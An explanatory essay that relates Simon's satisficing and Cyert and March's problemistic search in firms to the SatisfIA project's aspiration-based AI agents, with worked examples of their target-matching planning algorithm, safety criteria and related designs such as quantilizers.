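# Cyert and March's Problemistic Search and Aspiration-Based AI Agents

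## Satisficing and the aspiration level

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March proposed that firms search for alternatives when results fall below an aspiration level, the lowest result they consider satisfactory, rather than looking for the best course of action. SatisfIA, a research project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs AI agents that pursue goals stated as constraints instead of maximizing an objective function. The comparison is useful because researchers have observed this behavior in firms for decades, but nobody yet knows how a similar AI agent would behave or whether it would be safer than one that maximizes.

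Decision makers are usually modeled as maximizers, which look for the option with the highest value of some objective function. Cyert and March took their alternative largely from Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). The three worked together on field studies of company decisions, and Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), describes Cyert and March's book as an expansion of that work.

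### What a maximizer has to know

Simon starts by dividing a choice into a set of alternatives, a set of outcomes, and a payoff for each outcome. Each alternative can lead to one or more of the outcomes, perhaps with known probabilities. He then states three textbook rules. If every alternative has one certain outcome, the chooser takes the alternative whose outcome has the highest payoff. If the probabilities are known, the chooser takes the alternative with the highest expected payoff, which is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A cautious chooser can instead take the alternative whose worst outcome has the highest payoff.

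All three rules require the chooser to describe every outcome exactly, which leaves no room for unanticipated consequences. He must also assign each outcome a payoff, or at least a definite range of payoffs, and rank any two outcomes consistently. The first two rules also require him to know which outcomes follow from each choice, either with certainty or with definite probabilities. Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people do these computations in choices of any complexity.

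Simon's doubts went back to a field study in Milwaukee in 1934 and 1935, which he recalls in his Nobel lecture. The school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds jointly and kept quarrelling over how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to textbook economics, they should have spent on each until the last dollar brought the same return. They couldn't, because nobody could measure how spending affected results. The two administrators also disagreed about what a playground was. One saw it as a green space in a crowded city, and the other as a place where children played under adult guidance.

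### The house sale

Simon's replacement begins with a cruder payoff that takes only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. For example, someone selling a house might regard $15,000 as an acceptable price, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. Psychologists would call this boundary the seller's aspiration level, and an economist would call it the price at which the owner is indifferent between selling and keeping the house.

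The chooser first picks out a set of satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an alternative whose possible outcomes all lie in that set. Once he finds one, he can stop. This is satisficing, accepting an option that is good enough without looking for the best one. The word itself came a year later, in a 1956 article (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, *Satisficing*, 2022).

Both $16,000 and $25,000 may be very satisfactory prices, but any sensible seller prefers $25,000. The obvious objection to scoring both as 1 is that the payoff then omits this preference. Simon has two replies, one of which concedes more than the other.

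The seller may never face the two prices together, because offers come one at a time and he has to accept or refuse each before he sees the next. If he is offered $16,000, the alternative is an unknown later offer, which might be $25,000 or might be $12,000. He needs a rule for when to stop waiting, and a threshold provides one.

The other reply is that the two-valued payoff may approximate a finer one. If the seller's satisfaction rises steeply with price at first and then more slowly, a single step from 0 to 1 approximates that curve tolerably well. Anyone who gives this reply accepts the critic's point that a finer scale exists and that $25,000 ranks higher on it. The approximation also works only if the curve flattens near the threshold. A seller who needs $25,000 to pay off a debt has a differently shaped curve, and $15,000 is the wrong place for the step in his case.

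Satisficing takes much less computation than optimizing because the chooser looks for a good option without having to grade all the others. Simon tried the procedure on two middle-game positions in chess. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. By looking only for moves that led to clearly won positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each case. The experiment was rough, but the reduction is so large that precise counts matter little.

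### Feasible plans and optimal plans

Simon explains the same distinction in terms of linear programming, a method for planning under constraints written as linear inequalities. For example, a plan for mobilizing an economy for war is feasible if it needs no more workers and no more steel than the economy has. It is optimal if it has the highest payoff of all the feasible plans. To tell whether a plan is feasible, a planner checks it against a list of limits, but finding the optimal plan requires knowing how it compares with every other feasible plan.

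A satisficing planner requires only that the payoff exceed a given amount, not that it be the highest possible. This requirement is one more inequality on the list of constraints, so the planner can check it with the ordinary methods of feasibility testing and doesn't need to know whether a better plan exists. Simon thought this could come close enough to optimizing for practical purposes, provided the planner sets the required payoff "reasonably". That is now the difficult part, because the planner will miss easy gains if the amount is too low and reject every plan if it is too high.

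Satisficing can also handle several payoffs at once without merging them. Simon's example is a person comparing two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of the work and prestige. A maximizer needs a complete ordering, so he must decide how much salary a better climate is worth. A satisficer sets a separate threshold for each payoff and accepts a job if it meets all of them. In symbols, an outcome with payoffs V₁, V₂ and so on is satisfactory if Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every i, where kᵢ is the threshold for payoff i. The payoffs need no common scale, and a high salary does not make up for a climate below its threshold. The same rule works for a group, with one payoff and one threshold for each member.

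SatisfIA's agents handle several quantities in a similar way. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) gives the example of an agent that should buy ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most one euro apiece. The agent never combines fruit and money into a single value. The person who sets the task builds any trade-off into the set of acceptable results. Unlike Simon's rule, the example sets an upper limit as well as a lower one on the number of pieces, so eleven is a failure. Dima and colleagues also require only that the expected totals fall inside the set, whereas Simon's rule accepts an alternative only if every possible outcome is satisfactory.

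### When nothing is good enough

Under a satisficing rule, there can be many satisfactory alternatives or none. Having too many is easy to deal with because people usually examine alternatives one at a time and take the first that passes. A chess player who sees a forced mate plays it without checking whether another move also mates.

If no alternative meets the aspiration level, the chooser can lower it. Simon offers what he calls a vague principle, that the level rises when satisfactory alternatives are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Over many choices, these adjustments tend to leave at least one satisfactory alternative, but only a few. Cyert and March later proposed a more definite rule for how firms revise the level, but Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, note that economists still have no accepted theory of how such levels change.

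The chooser can instead leave the level where it is and widen the set of alternatives. Simon separates the alternatives open to someone from the smaller set he actually considers, and if he finds nothing satisfactory in the smaller set, he may look outside it. The house seller might advertise in another town, or let the house. In a footnote, Simon reports trying a problem about a hot-dog stand on students and friends. One of the permitted choices would lead to either a very large profit or ruin, depending on an event whose probability they could not compute. The students and friends were extremely reluctant to stay within the permitted choices, and tried to invent new ones that depended less on the event.

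Most choosers presumably widen the set of alternatives to some extent and lower their aspiration level to some extent. Simon defines an organism as more persistent the more it relies on widening the set relative to lowering the level. A persistent seller keeps asking $15,000 and finds new buyers, while a less persistent one drops the price to $14,000.

Simon does not define an optimal degree of persistence in searching for alternatives, because the people he describes generally don't know the cost of finding new ones and have no weights for comparing one payoff with another. If the payoff and the search cost could both be measured in money, there would be an optimum, and we could call one seller more rational than another.

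### Where the threshold comes from

In the appendix, though, he does go down it, for a seller who has the knowledge that most sellers lack. Each day this seller sets an acceptance price. If any offers exceed it he takes the highest, and otherwise he keeps the house and sets a new price for the next day. Suppose he knows, for every day, how probable each offer is. Simon shows that he can then choose the acceptance prices that maximize the expected sale price. Write d(i) for the acceptance price on day i, and W(i+1) for the sale price he can expect if he still owns the house the next morning and sets all later prices optimally. The best rule is

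d(i) = W(i+1).

The seller should refuse any offer worth less than waiting and accept any offer worth more. If there is a last day on which he is certain to sell, he can work backward from it to find the value of waiting on each earlier day.

Suppose the seller receives one offer a day, equally likely to be $13,000, $15,000 or $20,000, and must take whatever comes on the third day. On that day he can expect $16,000, the average of the three. His acceptance price on the second day is therefore $16,000, so he accepts only the $20,000 offer. If he waits until the second day, he can expect ($16,000 + $16,000 + $20,000) / 3, or about $17,333, which is his acceptance price on the first day.

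A seller who accepts the first offer that meets his threshold is still a maximizer if he Calculated that threshold by maximizing. The calculation requires, in Simon's words, "virtually complete information" about the offers on all later days. A seller without this information sets his price quite high at first, watches the offers, and gradually raises or lowers the price until he gets an offer he accepts.

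The two sellers may look the same from outside. Both can start with a high price and lower it, and both sell to the first buyer who meets their price, so sales records alone may not distinguish them. One also has to know how each seller set his price. For this reason, SatisfIA's *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* defines a maximizer as an agent whose decision algorithm takes an objective function and runs an optimization on it. Otherwise every agent would count as a maximizer, because one can always find, after the fact, some function that its action maximizes.

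A threshold is therefore a means of maximizing if the decision maker, or whoever designed it, has an objective function and picks the threshold that scores best on that function. Without such a function, the threshold is a substitute for maximizing. Its level comes from somewhere else, such as past experience or an instruction, and reaching it is the whole goal. Better information about the offers would give the calculating seller a new optimal price. It might also change the other seller's mind, but nothing in his goal determines what the new level should be.

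Economists mostly used thresholds as a means of optimizing. In George Stigler's 1961 theory of search, a buyer keeps looking until the cost of looking further equals the expected gain, which Simon described as pouring the idea back into "the old bottle of classical utility maximization". Statisticians also found thresholds in optimal rules. In the secretary problem, an employer sees candidates in random order and cannot go back to one already rejected. As Artinger and colleagues recount, the employer has the best chance of hiring the top candidate by rejecting about the first 37 percent and then hiring the first who is better than all of them. Management researchers still study thresholds in this way. In *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations*, Denrell (2025) treats the aspiration level that induces the optimal amount of search as dependent on how fast the environment changes.

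Authors use the word "satisficing" in different senses. Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues (2025), in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, use it for a method that steers a language model's answers toward maximum helpfulness while keeping harmlessness above a threshold, which is maximizing under a constraint. SatisfIA explicitly rejects using aspirations to maximize reward and assumes no underlying utility function. It also departs from Simon's open-ended threshold. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* gives the agent the task of making an expected result equal to a target, on the ground that an agent told to achieve "at least" that much could still maximize.

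The best evidence for thresholds as a substitute comes from business. Artinger and colleagues describe a study of online used-car prices in which almost all dealers started with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals, usually by a set amount, until the car sold. Two nearly identical cars on the same lot could carry different prices because one had stood there longer. A standard equilibrium model fitted the average price and the spread of prices across the market, but the simple rule, unlike the model, predicted how dealers changed a price over time. Dealers also adjusted the wait to the local market. They cut prices sooner where there were more people and more competing dealers, since a car that had not sold in a busy market was unlikely to sell at that price.

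## How firms search when results fall short

A decision maker who finds no satisfactory alternative can search for more or lower the aspiration level, and Simon left open how people combine the two. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, Cyert and March proposed rules for both. They called the search "problemistic" because a specific problem triggers it and solving that problem ends it.

### What starts a search and what ends it

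A firm has a problem when it misses one of its goals, or when its managers expect it to miss one soon. It then searches until it either finds an alternative that meets the goal or lowers the goal until some available alternative meets it. Since both outcomes count as solutions, an outsider who sees a firm stop searching can't conclude that anything has improved.

Cyert and March describe this search as motivated, simple-minded and biased. It is motivated because managers search to remove a particular problem, not out of general curiosity about the business, and they lose interest once the figures recover. People with a pet project, such as expanding their own department or cutting costs in another, take advantage of this by looking out for a crisis that the project might solve.

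Search is simple-minded because managers start by assuming that the cause of a problem lies near the symptom and that a new solution will resemble the old one. When sales fall, they look first at the sales department and consider small changes to what it already does, such as a different price or a new advertising campaign. If that fails, they consider other departments and less familiar remedies, and they also turn to parts of the firm that can't easily defend themselves. For example, a research laboratory that had nothing to do with the fall in sales may lose part of its budget because nobody can show what it contributes to this year's sales.

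The bias comes from the people who search. Engineers are likely to find a fault in the product, and salespeople are likely to find the price too high. People's hopes influence their forecasts, and departments with conflicting interests give each other slanted information. Two firms with the same shortfall can therefore choose different remedies.

With these rules, managers need much less knowledge than a maximizer does. Until the nearby remedies run out, they only have to know which goal the firm missed and what it is doing now. But a mediocre remedy nearby ends the search, so the firm may never look at a better one further away.

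### Several goals and some slack

Cyert and March saw the firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others who want different things. The firm has goals for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit, but no formula for combining them. Each goal is a separate constraint with its own aspiration level, much like the thresholds of Simon's job seeker.

Firms also attend to these goals in turn. A production manager wants long, steady runs, while the sales staff want to fill special orders quickly. The firm may keep production smooth until customers complain, then favor customers until costs rise. It never decides how much smooth production to give up to satisfy a customer. Dealing with one complaint at a time lets it keep goals that it could not fully meet together.

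A firm can withstand a drop in income partly because it has organizational slack, meaning resources it holds or pays out beyond what it needs to keep its members and operations going. Examples are wages higher than the staff would accept, dividends higher than shareholders require, and departments that have grown without much scrutiny. Managers rarely plan slack as a reserve, but it works as one. Suppose a firm takes in 100 and needs 85 to keep all its members. If its income drops to 90, it can cut its slack from 15 to 5 without losing anyone. In good years, slack absorbs part of the extra income, so aspirations rise less than they otherwise would.

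Slack can also hide a problem. A firm that misses its profit goal will probably find savings in its own offices before it learns why customers prefer a rival's product. The savings bring profit back to the aspiration level, so the firm stops searching.

### How the aspiration level moves

For revising an aspiration level, Cyert and March proposed a weighted average. Bromiley and Harris (2014), in *A comparison of alternative measures of organizational aspirations*, give the rule from the 1992 edition of the book:

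A(t) = a₁A(t−1) + a₂P(t−1) + a₃C(t−1)

Here A is the aspiration level, P is the firm's own performance, C is the performance of comparable firms, and t is the year. The weights a₁, a₂ and a₃ add up to 1.

Suppose the new aspiration level gives a weight of 0.5 to the old level, 0.3 to the firm's own results and 0.2 to its peers' results. If the old level was 100, the firm achieved 80 and its peers achieved 90, the new level is 50 + 24 + 18 = 92. If the results stay the same, the level falls to 88 the next year, then to 86 and 85, halving its distance from 84 each time. When the level settles at 84, the firm is still 4 short and dissatisfied, because its peers' results hold the level up.

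If a firm ignores its peers, using weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, its aspiration level falls from 100 to 90, 85 and 82.5. It eventually settles at 80, so the shortfall disappears even though the firm has not improved.

If results never change, the aspiration level settles at (a₂P + a₃C) / (a₂ + a₃). The weight on the old level affects only how long it takes to settle. As long as peers carry some weight, the firm ends up dissatisfied if they do better than it does and satisfied if they do worse. With the first set of weights and peers at 70, for example, the level drops to 88, 82 and then 79, so a firm stuck at 80 no longer has a shortfall to prompt a search.

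Researchers have found more support for the components of this rule than for averaging them. Bromiley and Harris compared the weighted average with two alternatives. In one, a firm keeps separate aspiration levels for its own past and for its industry. In the other, a firm switches between targets, aiming for the industry average when it is below that average and for 5 percent more than its own last result when it is above. They tested how well each version explained research spending, income uncertainty, and accounting restatements that followed serious irregularities, and they repeated the comparison with six measures of performance. Both alternatives performed clearly better than the weighted average, and separate levels did somewhat better than switching.

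One reason may be that averaging gives strange results for successful firms. Bromiley and Harris point to a 2003 study by Henrich Greve, who estimated weights of 0.8 on the industry and 0.2 on the firm's own record. With those weights, a firm that regularly earns 120 in an industry that averages 100 would aspire to 104, well below what it already achieves.

Like most researchers in this field, Bromiley and Harris did not observe aspirations directly, but calculated them from past results and checked which calculation best predicted behavior. Luo and Shinkle (2024), in *Environmental Context and Organizational Aspiration Determination*, measured aspirations more directly, using the sales targets in managers' compensation plans at US public companies from 2006 to 2016. They found that the weights vary with the firm's environment. In fast-changing environments, firms gave more weight to recent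 results, both their own and their peers', and less to the old target. In complex environments, they gave more weight to their own results and less to their peers' results and the old target. If the rule holds, firms in complex environments should get used to poor results sooner and be less troubled by trailing better peers.

### What firms do below the level

Cyert and March tested their ideas partly by simulation. *Models in a behavioral theory of the firm* (Cyert, Feigenbaum and March, 1959) presents a computer model of a duopoly, a market with two sellers. Each simulated firm forecasts its rival's behavior and the demand for its product, estimates its costs and sets a profit goal. If no plan meets the goal, the firm reexamines its costs, then its demand forecast, and finally the goal itself. The 1963 book contains a later duopoly model, which *Historical Roots of the A Behavioral Theory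 of the Firm Model* describes as arguably the first computational model to use organizational concepts within a substantial theory.

*Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model* reports two later studies of the book's version. In the first, the two firms had identical routines, except that one reacted more strongly to events such as a missed profit goal. Stronger reactions led to higher costs, partly through slack. The second study compared the simulated market with eight stylized facts, which are broad regularities that economists have observed in markets with few sellers. The model matched five and partly matched two more. That is a respectable result for firms that never calculate an optimum, but it shows only that such rules could produce these patterns, and other rules might too.

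To test whether real firms react to an aspiration level, researchers usually check whether firms behave differently above and below it. Greve did this for radio stations in *Performance, Aspirations, and Risky Organizational Change* (1998). He gave each station one aspiration level based on its own past results, with recent results counting most, and another based on the industry's current results. Stations were more likely to make risky changes, such as switching to a new program format, when they performed below these levels. Above them, change became less likely but did not stop. This broadly fits the theory, although a strict satisficer would stop making such changes once it reached its aspiration level.

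*Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback – Response Relationship*, a later meta-analysis, combined 263 effect sizes from 156 studies. Nearly all of this research starts from the prediction that firms respond more to bad results than to good ones, but the findings conflict considerably. The response depends on the firm's situation and on which response the researcher measures. Another version of the analysis found stronger evidence that firms search after a shortfall than that they change. This is consistent with Cyert and March's theory, in which a search can end with a lower aspiration level and no change. But that possibility also makes the theory harder to refute unless researchers can observe the aspiration level.

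Findings on risk-taking probably conflict in part because of a second threshold, the survival point, below which managers think the firm's existence is at risk. *Signposts for Problemistic Search* (Zeijen, Romagnoli and Marengo, 2025) reviews studies which found that firms pay most attention to whichever threshold is closer to their current performance. A firm slightly below its aspiration level may gamble to get back above it. If its results keep falling, survival becomes more pressing, and the same gamble may look too dangerous. Both situations count as "performance below aspiration", so a study that averages over them can find more risk-taking, less, or no effect.

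A firm can also hide a shortfall from investors by reporting false figures, without finding a better way of doing business. Bromiley and Harris cite earlier research that linked financial misrepresentation to performance relative to aspirations.

### Where the search leads

Most of these studies measure a firm's results and some later response, but reveal little about which alternatives the firm considered in between. Hart Posen and colleagues complained in their 2018 review, *Renewing Research on Problemistic Search*, that researchers had "largely blackboxed the search process itself". In *Where to Search?* (2018), Greve suggested that where firms look after missing a broad goal such as profit might depend on who holds power in the firm, biases in managers' thinking, or events outside the firm. He thought it would take much more empirical work to tell these explanations apart.

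Company records don't show what would have happened if a firm had searched differently, so Zeijen and colleagues simulated the search. Each simulated firm, or agent, faces several yes-or-no choices about how to run its business. Ten choices would allow 1,024 combinations, each with its own performance. The choices interact, so whether one change helps depends on the firm's other choices. One can picture the combinations as a landscape in which height stands for performance. The more the choices interact, the more separate peaks the landscape has.

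In the standard version of this model, an agent changes one choice at a time and accepts only improvements. It soon reaches a local peak, a combination that no single change can improve, and stays there even if a much higher peak exists.

Zeijen and colleagues replaced this rule with two thresholds, both defined by rank. With an aspiration level of 0.75 and a survival point of 0.25, an agent's target is the top quarter of the population, and it never makes a change that would put it in the bottom quarter. In each period, an agent below its aspiration level checks every combination one change away. If any of them would reach the aspiration level, it picks one of those at random. Otherwise it picks at random among those that stay above the survival point. If there are none, it keeps its current combination.

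An agent that can't yet reach its aspiration level treats all options between the two thresholds as equally acceptable, so it will accept one that lowers its performance. That change may lead to a combination from which it can reach a higher peak. For example, a firm might adopt a new process that lowers its results at first and improves them only after further changes.

When all agents had the same two thresholds, the aspiration level mattered more in the short run and the survival point more in the long run. A higher aspiration level kept more agents searching at the start, but later results depended on whether they could still move. Populations with a very low survival point eventually found the highest peak in the landscape, provided the aspiration level was above roughly 0.4. Agents did worst when they had a very high aspiration level and a survival point that ruled out poor performance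 along the way.

The thresholds also move, because they depend on rank. As some agents find better combinations, the performance needed to stay out of the bottom quarter rises. Steps that were acceptable earlier become unacceptable, and agents that have not yet found a good route get stuck. The aspiration level rises in the same way, until only the highest few peaks satisfy anyone. Because the aspiration level follows the best performers, many agents end up at the maximum even though they satisfice at every step and aim no higher than the top quarter.

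Tolerating losses takes time, which a firm with competitors may not have. In another experiment, Zeijen and colleagues put together 90 agents with nine combinations of thresholds and had five drop out each period, with poor performers at greater risk. Agents with the moderate thresholds of 0.75 and 0.25 now survived best. Those with the lowest survival point and the highest aspiration level kept searching, and those with two thresholds close together hardly searched. The least ambitious and most tolerant agents came to dominate only when competition was very weak, with one agent leaving per period, and only from about period 500.

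These results depend on how the agents search. The agents can see how well each neighboring option would perform before they adopt it. Real managers cannot, but adding errors to the agents' judgment left the basic results unchanged. Agents get stuck because they don't accept moves that lower their performance, even when they are already doing badly. Having stuck agents move at random instead of staying put mattered more than adding errors, and all of them then reached the best outcomes in the long run.

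Zeijen and colleagues illustrate the trap with Research In Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry, in the late 2000s. The company had done well with physical keyboards and professional customers before the iPhone and Android phones raised the standard. It responded with a clickable screen and an app store, both fairly close to what it already did. It was reluctant to give up the keyboard entirely because it expected the immediate loss to be too great, and it never got back to its aspiration level. This is an interpretation that the simulation can't confirm, but the results suggest that accepting larger losses would have helped the company only if it had also stopped aiming to be the dominant smartphone maker.

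## How SatisfIA's agents aim at a target

Firms have to search because their managers don't know which results are possible. A SatisfIA agent instead starts with a model of its task, calculates the range of results it could bring about, and acts so that the expected result matches the task's target.

### Why the project avoids maximizing

The project's members doubt that anyone can write down an objective function that a very capable agent could safely maximize. People have never agreed on a set of values. Even if they did, someone would have to turn those values into a formula that a computer can evaluate, and check that the agent follows it. An imperfect formula is subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

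SatisfIA's example is a system that manages the climate. The project would tell it to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP, rather than to maximize some complicated function of temperature and GDP. A badly chosen range can also leave out something important, so the argument depends on the agent doing less damage when it has no reason to push a measure as far as it will go.

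The team asks readers to accept several assumptions for the sake of argument. The agent must not maximize any function of the state or history of the world. To ensure this, programmers write the decision algorithm themselves instead of letting it emerge from training. They keep it separate from the world model, which describes the states each action can lead to and how likely they are. This separation rules out agents that consist of a single trained network, as many agents based on language models do. The team studies planning with an accurate world model first and leaves learning for later.

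### The attempt with reinforcement learning

The project began with learning. Clément Dumas, an intern whom Heitzig supervised, modified Q-learning, a method in which an agent estimates from experience how much reward it can expect after each action. An ordinary Q-learning agent takes the action with the highest estimate. In *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, Dumas (2023) first had the agent aim a fixed fraction of the way from its lowest estimate to its highest at every step. This prevents maximizing, but the agent's reward is hard to predict. In one small example with a maximum of 20, an agent that aims halfway at each step can expect only 5.

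Dumas then gave the agent a target for the whole task. He showed that the agent can fail to meet it on average if it keeps track of the target in the obvious way, by subtracting each reward as it arrives. Suppose the target is 10 and the first step brings either 1 or 15, with equal probability. After a reward of 1, the agent can collect 9 more and finish on 10. After a reward of 15, it would have to lose 5, which is impossible in this example, so it finishes on 15. Its average total is therefore 12.5.

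His solution was to rescale the remaining target so that it always stays within reach. In theory this meets the target exactly, but the agent needs accurate estimates of the rewards, while an ordinary Q-learning agent only has to identify the best action. Early results were promising for bandit problems, in which each choice brings a random reward and doesn't affect later choices. The agents did worse in a simple grid world where the reward came only at the end. *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, a post about the same work, reports that plain subtraction gave more stable results than rescaling. Since these difficulties had more to do with the learning algorithms than with aspirations, Heitzig switched to planning, where the agent can calculate the quantities it needs from its world model.

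### The basic algorithm

In the simplest case, a task concerns one evaluation metric, such as a household's stock of apples, and the agent does not assume that more is better. The Total is the sum of all changes in this metric over the task. The agent has to make the expected Total equal a target.

Before acting, the agent calculates two policies, which are rules that give its action in each state. One would make the expected Total as high as possible, and the other as low as possible. Like Simon's house seller with complete information, the agent finds them by working backward from the end. The two policies give it a feasibility interval for every state and every action, which is the range of expected Totals it can still bring about from there. In each state, it then goes through five steps:

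1. Give each action its own target. If the current target lies in the action's feasibility interval, keep it. Otherwise, move it to the nearer end of the interval.
2. Pick one action whose target is no higher than the current target, and one whose target is no lower.
3. Choose between these two at random, with probabilities that make the average of their targets equal the current target.
4. Take the chosen action and observe the new state.
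5. Set the new target at the same relative position in the new state's interval as the action's target had in the action's interval.

Suppose an agent should bring home 2.5 apples on average. It can walk to the market, take the bus or stay at home. Walking always gets it there. The bus arrives in time with probability 2/3, and otherwise the agent returns with nothing. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples.

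| Action | Feasibility interval | Target after step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

If the agent picks staying and walking in step 2, it walks with probability 5/6 and then buys one pack. On average it brings home 5/6 × 3 = 2.5 apples.

If the agent picks staying and the bus, it takes the bus for certain, because the target for the bus is already 2.5. This is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if the bus arrives in time, the new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. If the bus is late, the new target is 0. The average is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5, as required. To get 3.75 apples on average at the market, the agent buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs with probability 1/4.

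The agent comes home with 0, 3 or 6 apples, never 2.5. This hardly matters for weekly shopping, where a surplus one week makes up for a shortage the next, but it would matter for a task the agent performs only once.

### What the guarantee covers

If the world model is correct and the initial target lies in the starting state's feasibility interval, the expected Total will equal the target. No policy can achieve a target outside that interval. The proof also assumes that there are finitely many states and that the agent never returns to an earlier one.

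Like the planning, the proof works backward. At the end of the task nothing more can change, so the remaining target is 0 and the agent meets it. The rest of the proof shows that the agent meets its target from an earlier state if it does so from every state that can follow. An action's feasibility interval is the probability-weighted average of the intervals of the states it can lead to, plus the expected change along the way. So if the agent aims a quarter of the way up each of those later intervals, its average result is a quarter of the way up the action's interval. The same holds for any other relative position, so the agent meets the target of whichever action it takes. Since step 3 makes those targets average to the current target, the agent meets that as well. It never has to subtract what it has already received, because the rescaling accounts for it.

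A much cruder agent could give the same guarantee. It would choose once, at random, between the maximizing and the minimizing policy and follow that policy to the end. The project's example is an agent meant to restore the pre-industrial climate. Suppose it could make the world up to 6 degrees colder or 12 degrees hotter than that. It would get exactly the right expected temperature by causing an ice age with probability 2/3 and runaway warming with probability 1/3.

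The basic algorithm was designed to avoid such extremes, but it doesn't always. If neither of the two actions it picks has an interval that contains the target, step 1 moves each action's target to an end of its interval. The agent then has to maximize for the rest of the task if it takes the lower action, and minimize if it takes the higher one. For instance, in the example with staying and walking, an agent that walks must buy as few apples as it can.

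The agent could avoid the ends of the intervals by rescaling targets in step 1 too, but its results would vary more. Suppose it can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and should end up with one. With the basic algorithm it always gets one, but with rescaling it would toss a coin on both days, and half the time it would end up with none or two. Another option is to calculate the intervals from a pair of more moderate policies, although the agent can then guarantee only targets between the results of those policies.

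### Ranges and several metrics

A task can also specify an interval, such as 19 to 23 apples. The agent then carries an interval from step to step instead of a single number, and a similar proof shows that the expected Total falls inside the original interval. If the upper end is the highest result possible, the agent starts out as a kind of satisficer. But Dima and colleagues point out that the interval can shrink, so its upper end may later be below the highest result the agent could still reach.

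Their algorithm can handle several metrics at once, such as apples, oranges and money. The acceptable results form a region that must be convex, so a straight line between any two points in it stays inside it. The feasible results also form a region, but its shape can be complicated, so Dima and colleagues work with a simplex inside it, which is a triangle for two metrics and a tetrahedron for three. Each corner represents the expected Totals of one reference policy, and these policies replace the maximizing and minimizing ones. When the agent moves to a new state, it maps the old simplex onto the new one, corner to corner, to find the new position of its target.

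To choose an action, the agent picks one candidate for each corner, to pull the result toward that corner, and one more freely from all available actions. For each candidate, it shifts a copy of the target region toward that candidate's simplex and, if necessary, shrinks the copy to fit. It then selects one of the candidates at random, giving the freely chosen one the highest probability that keeps the average result in the target region.

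Preparing for a task takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and a next state. Each decision takes time proportional to the number of actions, regardless of the number of states. Dima and colleagues could not prove how long it takes to find suitable reference policies, but in simulations with one to eight metrics, finding them took fewer than 2d + 1 attempts on average, where d is the number of metrics. This is efficient for a planner, but a realistic task may have far too many transitions to list. For such tasks, they suggest learning the reference policies, and they report encouraging preliminary results for a single metric. The agent would then again depend on accurate estimates, which caused problems for Dumas.

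Using several metrics also helps with the climate problem. For example, a metric can equal 1 if an ice age occurs and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of an ice age. The task can then require this probability to stay below 1 percent, if whoever sets the task has thought of ice ages. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes a planning method that, whenever possible, keeps the actual result within set limits, not just the expected one. But it does so by minimizing the expected violation of those limits, which makes it a maximizer by SatisfIA's definition.

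### Choosing among acceptable actions

Usually only one policy, or very few, will maximize a given function, while many can meet an expectation. The project aims to use this freedom to make the agent safer. In step 2, the agent can compare actions by safety criteria, which are general measures of an action's risk, such as how much it changes the environment. These criteria are meant to work without detailed knowledge of human values.

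One of the project's worked examples shows that good criteria are hard to find. An agent has seven days to obtain fourteen apples, and each day it can harvest or eat up to six. Harvesting two a day would be enough.

The first criterion penalizes an action if its target is far from the middle of its feasibility interval, because an agent with a target near either end has to behave almost like a maximizer or a minimizer. An agent that minimizes this penalty harvests six apples on the first day, six on the second and two on the third, and then rests. It starts with six because this moves the middle of the interval as close as possible to the target of fourteen.

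The second criterion penalizes large changes on a single day, so the agent does nothing for four days, harvests two apples on the fifth, and then harvests the maximum of six on each of the last two days. Adding the two penalties doesn't solve the problem either, since the agent still harvests six apples on the first day. Both criteria account only for the next step, not for what the agent will have to do later.

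Disordering potential looks further ahead. It measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried, or if it malfunctioned. Dima and colleagues define it as the highest possible Shannon entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability, of the states that follow. They calculate it backward from the end of the task, where it is 0:

H(s, a) = average over next states s′ of [−log P(s′ | s, a) + H(s′)]

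H(s) = log of the sum of exp(H(s, a)) over all actions a

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. The value is higher when an action has uncertain results or leads to states with many options. In the apple-shopping example, staying at home scores 0, walking scores log 2 (about 0.69), and taking the bus scores log 3 (about 1.10). The value measures unpredictability, which is only loosely related to danger, so the agent would tend to avoid the bus even though a late bus does no harm beyond a missing pack of apples.

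The agent uses such criteria to weight a random draw of candidate actions, with probabilities proportional to exp(−β × penalty). A higher β makes it avoid penalized actions more strictly. SatisfIA's researchers don't want it to simply minimize the criteria, because an incomplete list of them would be another misspecified objective function. Dima and colleagues add that a randomly chosen action is very unlikely to be harmful in some special way. This is only reassuring if few of the acceptable actions are dangerous. Heitzig thinks there may be too many dangerous ones to rely on chance alone, so he wants safety criteria as well.

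### Related designs

Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, also choose at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a human would be likely to take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks randomly from the top few percent. If it picks from the top 10 percent, its expected harm is at most ten times that of following the base distribution. SatisfIA's guarantee puts no such limit on harm, but its agents need neither a utility function nor a base distribution.

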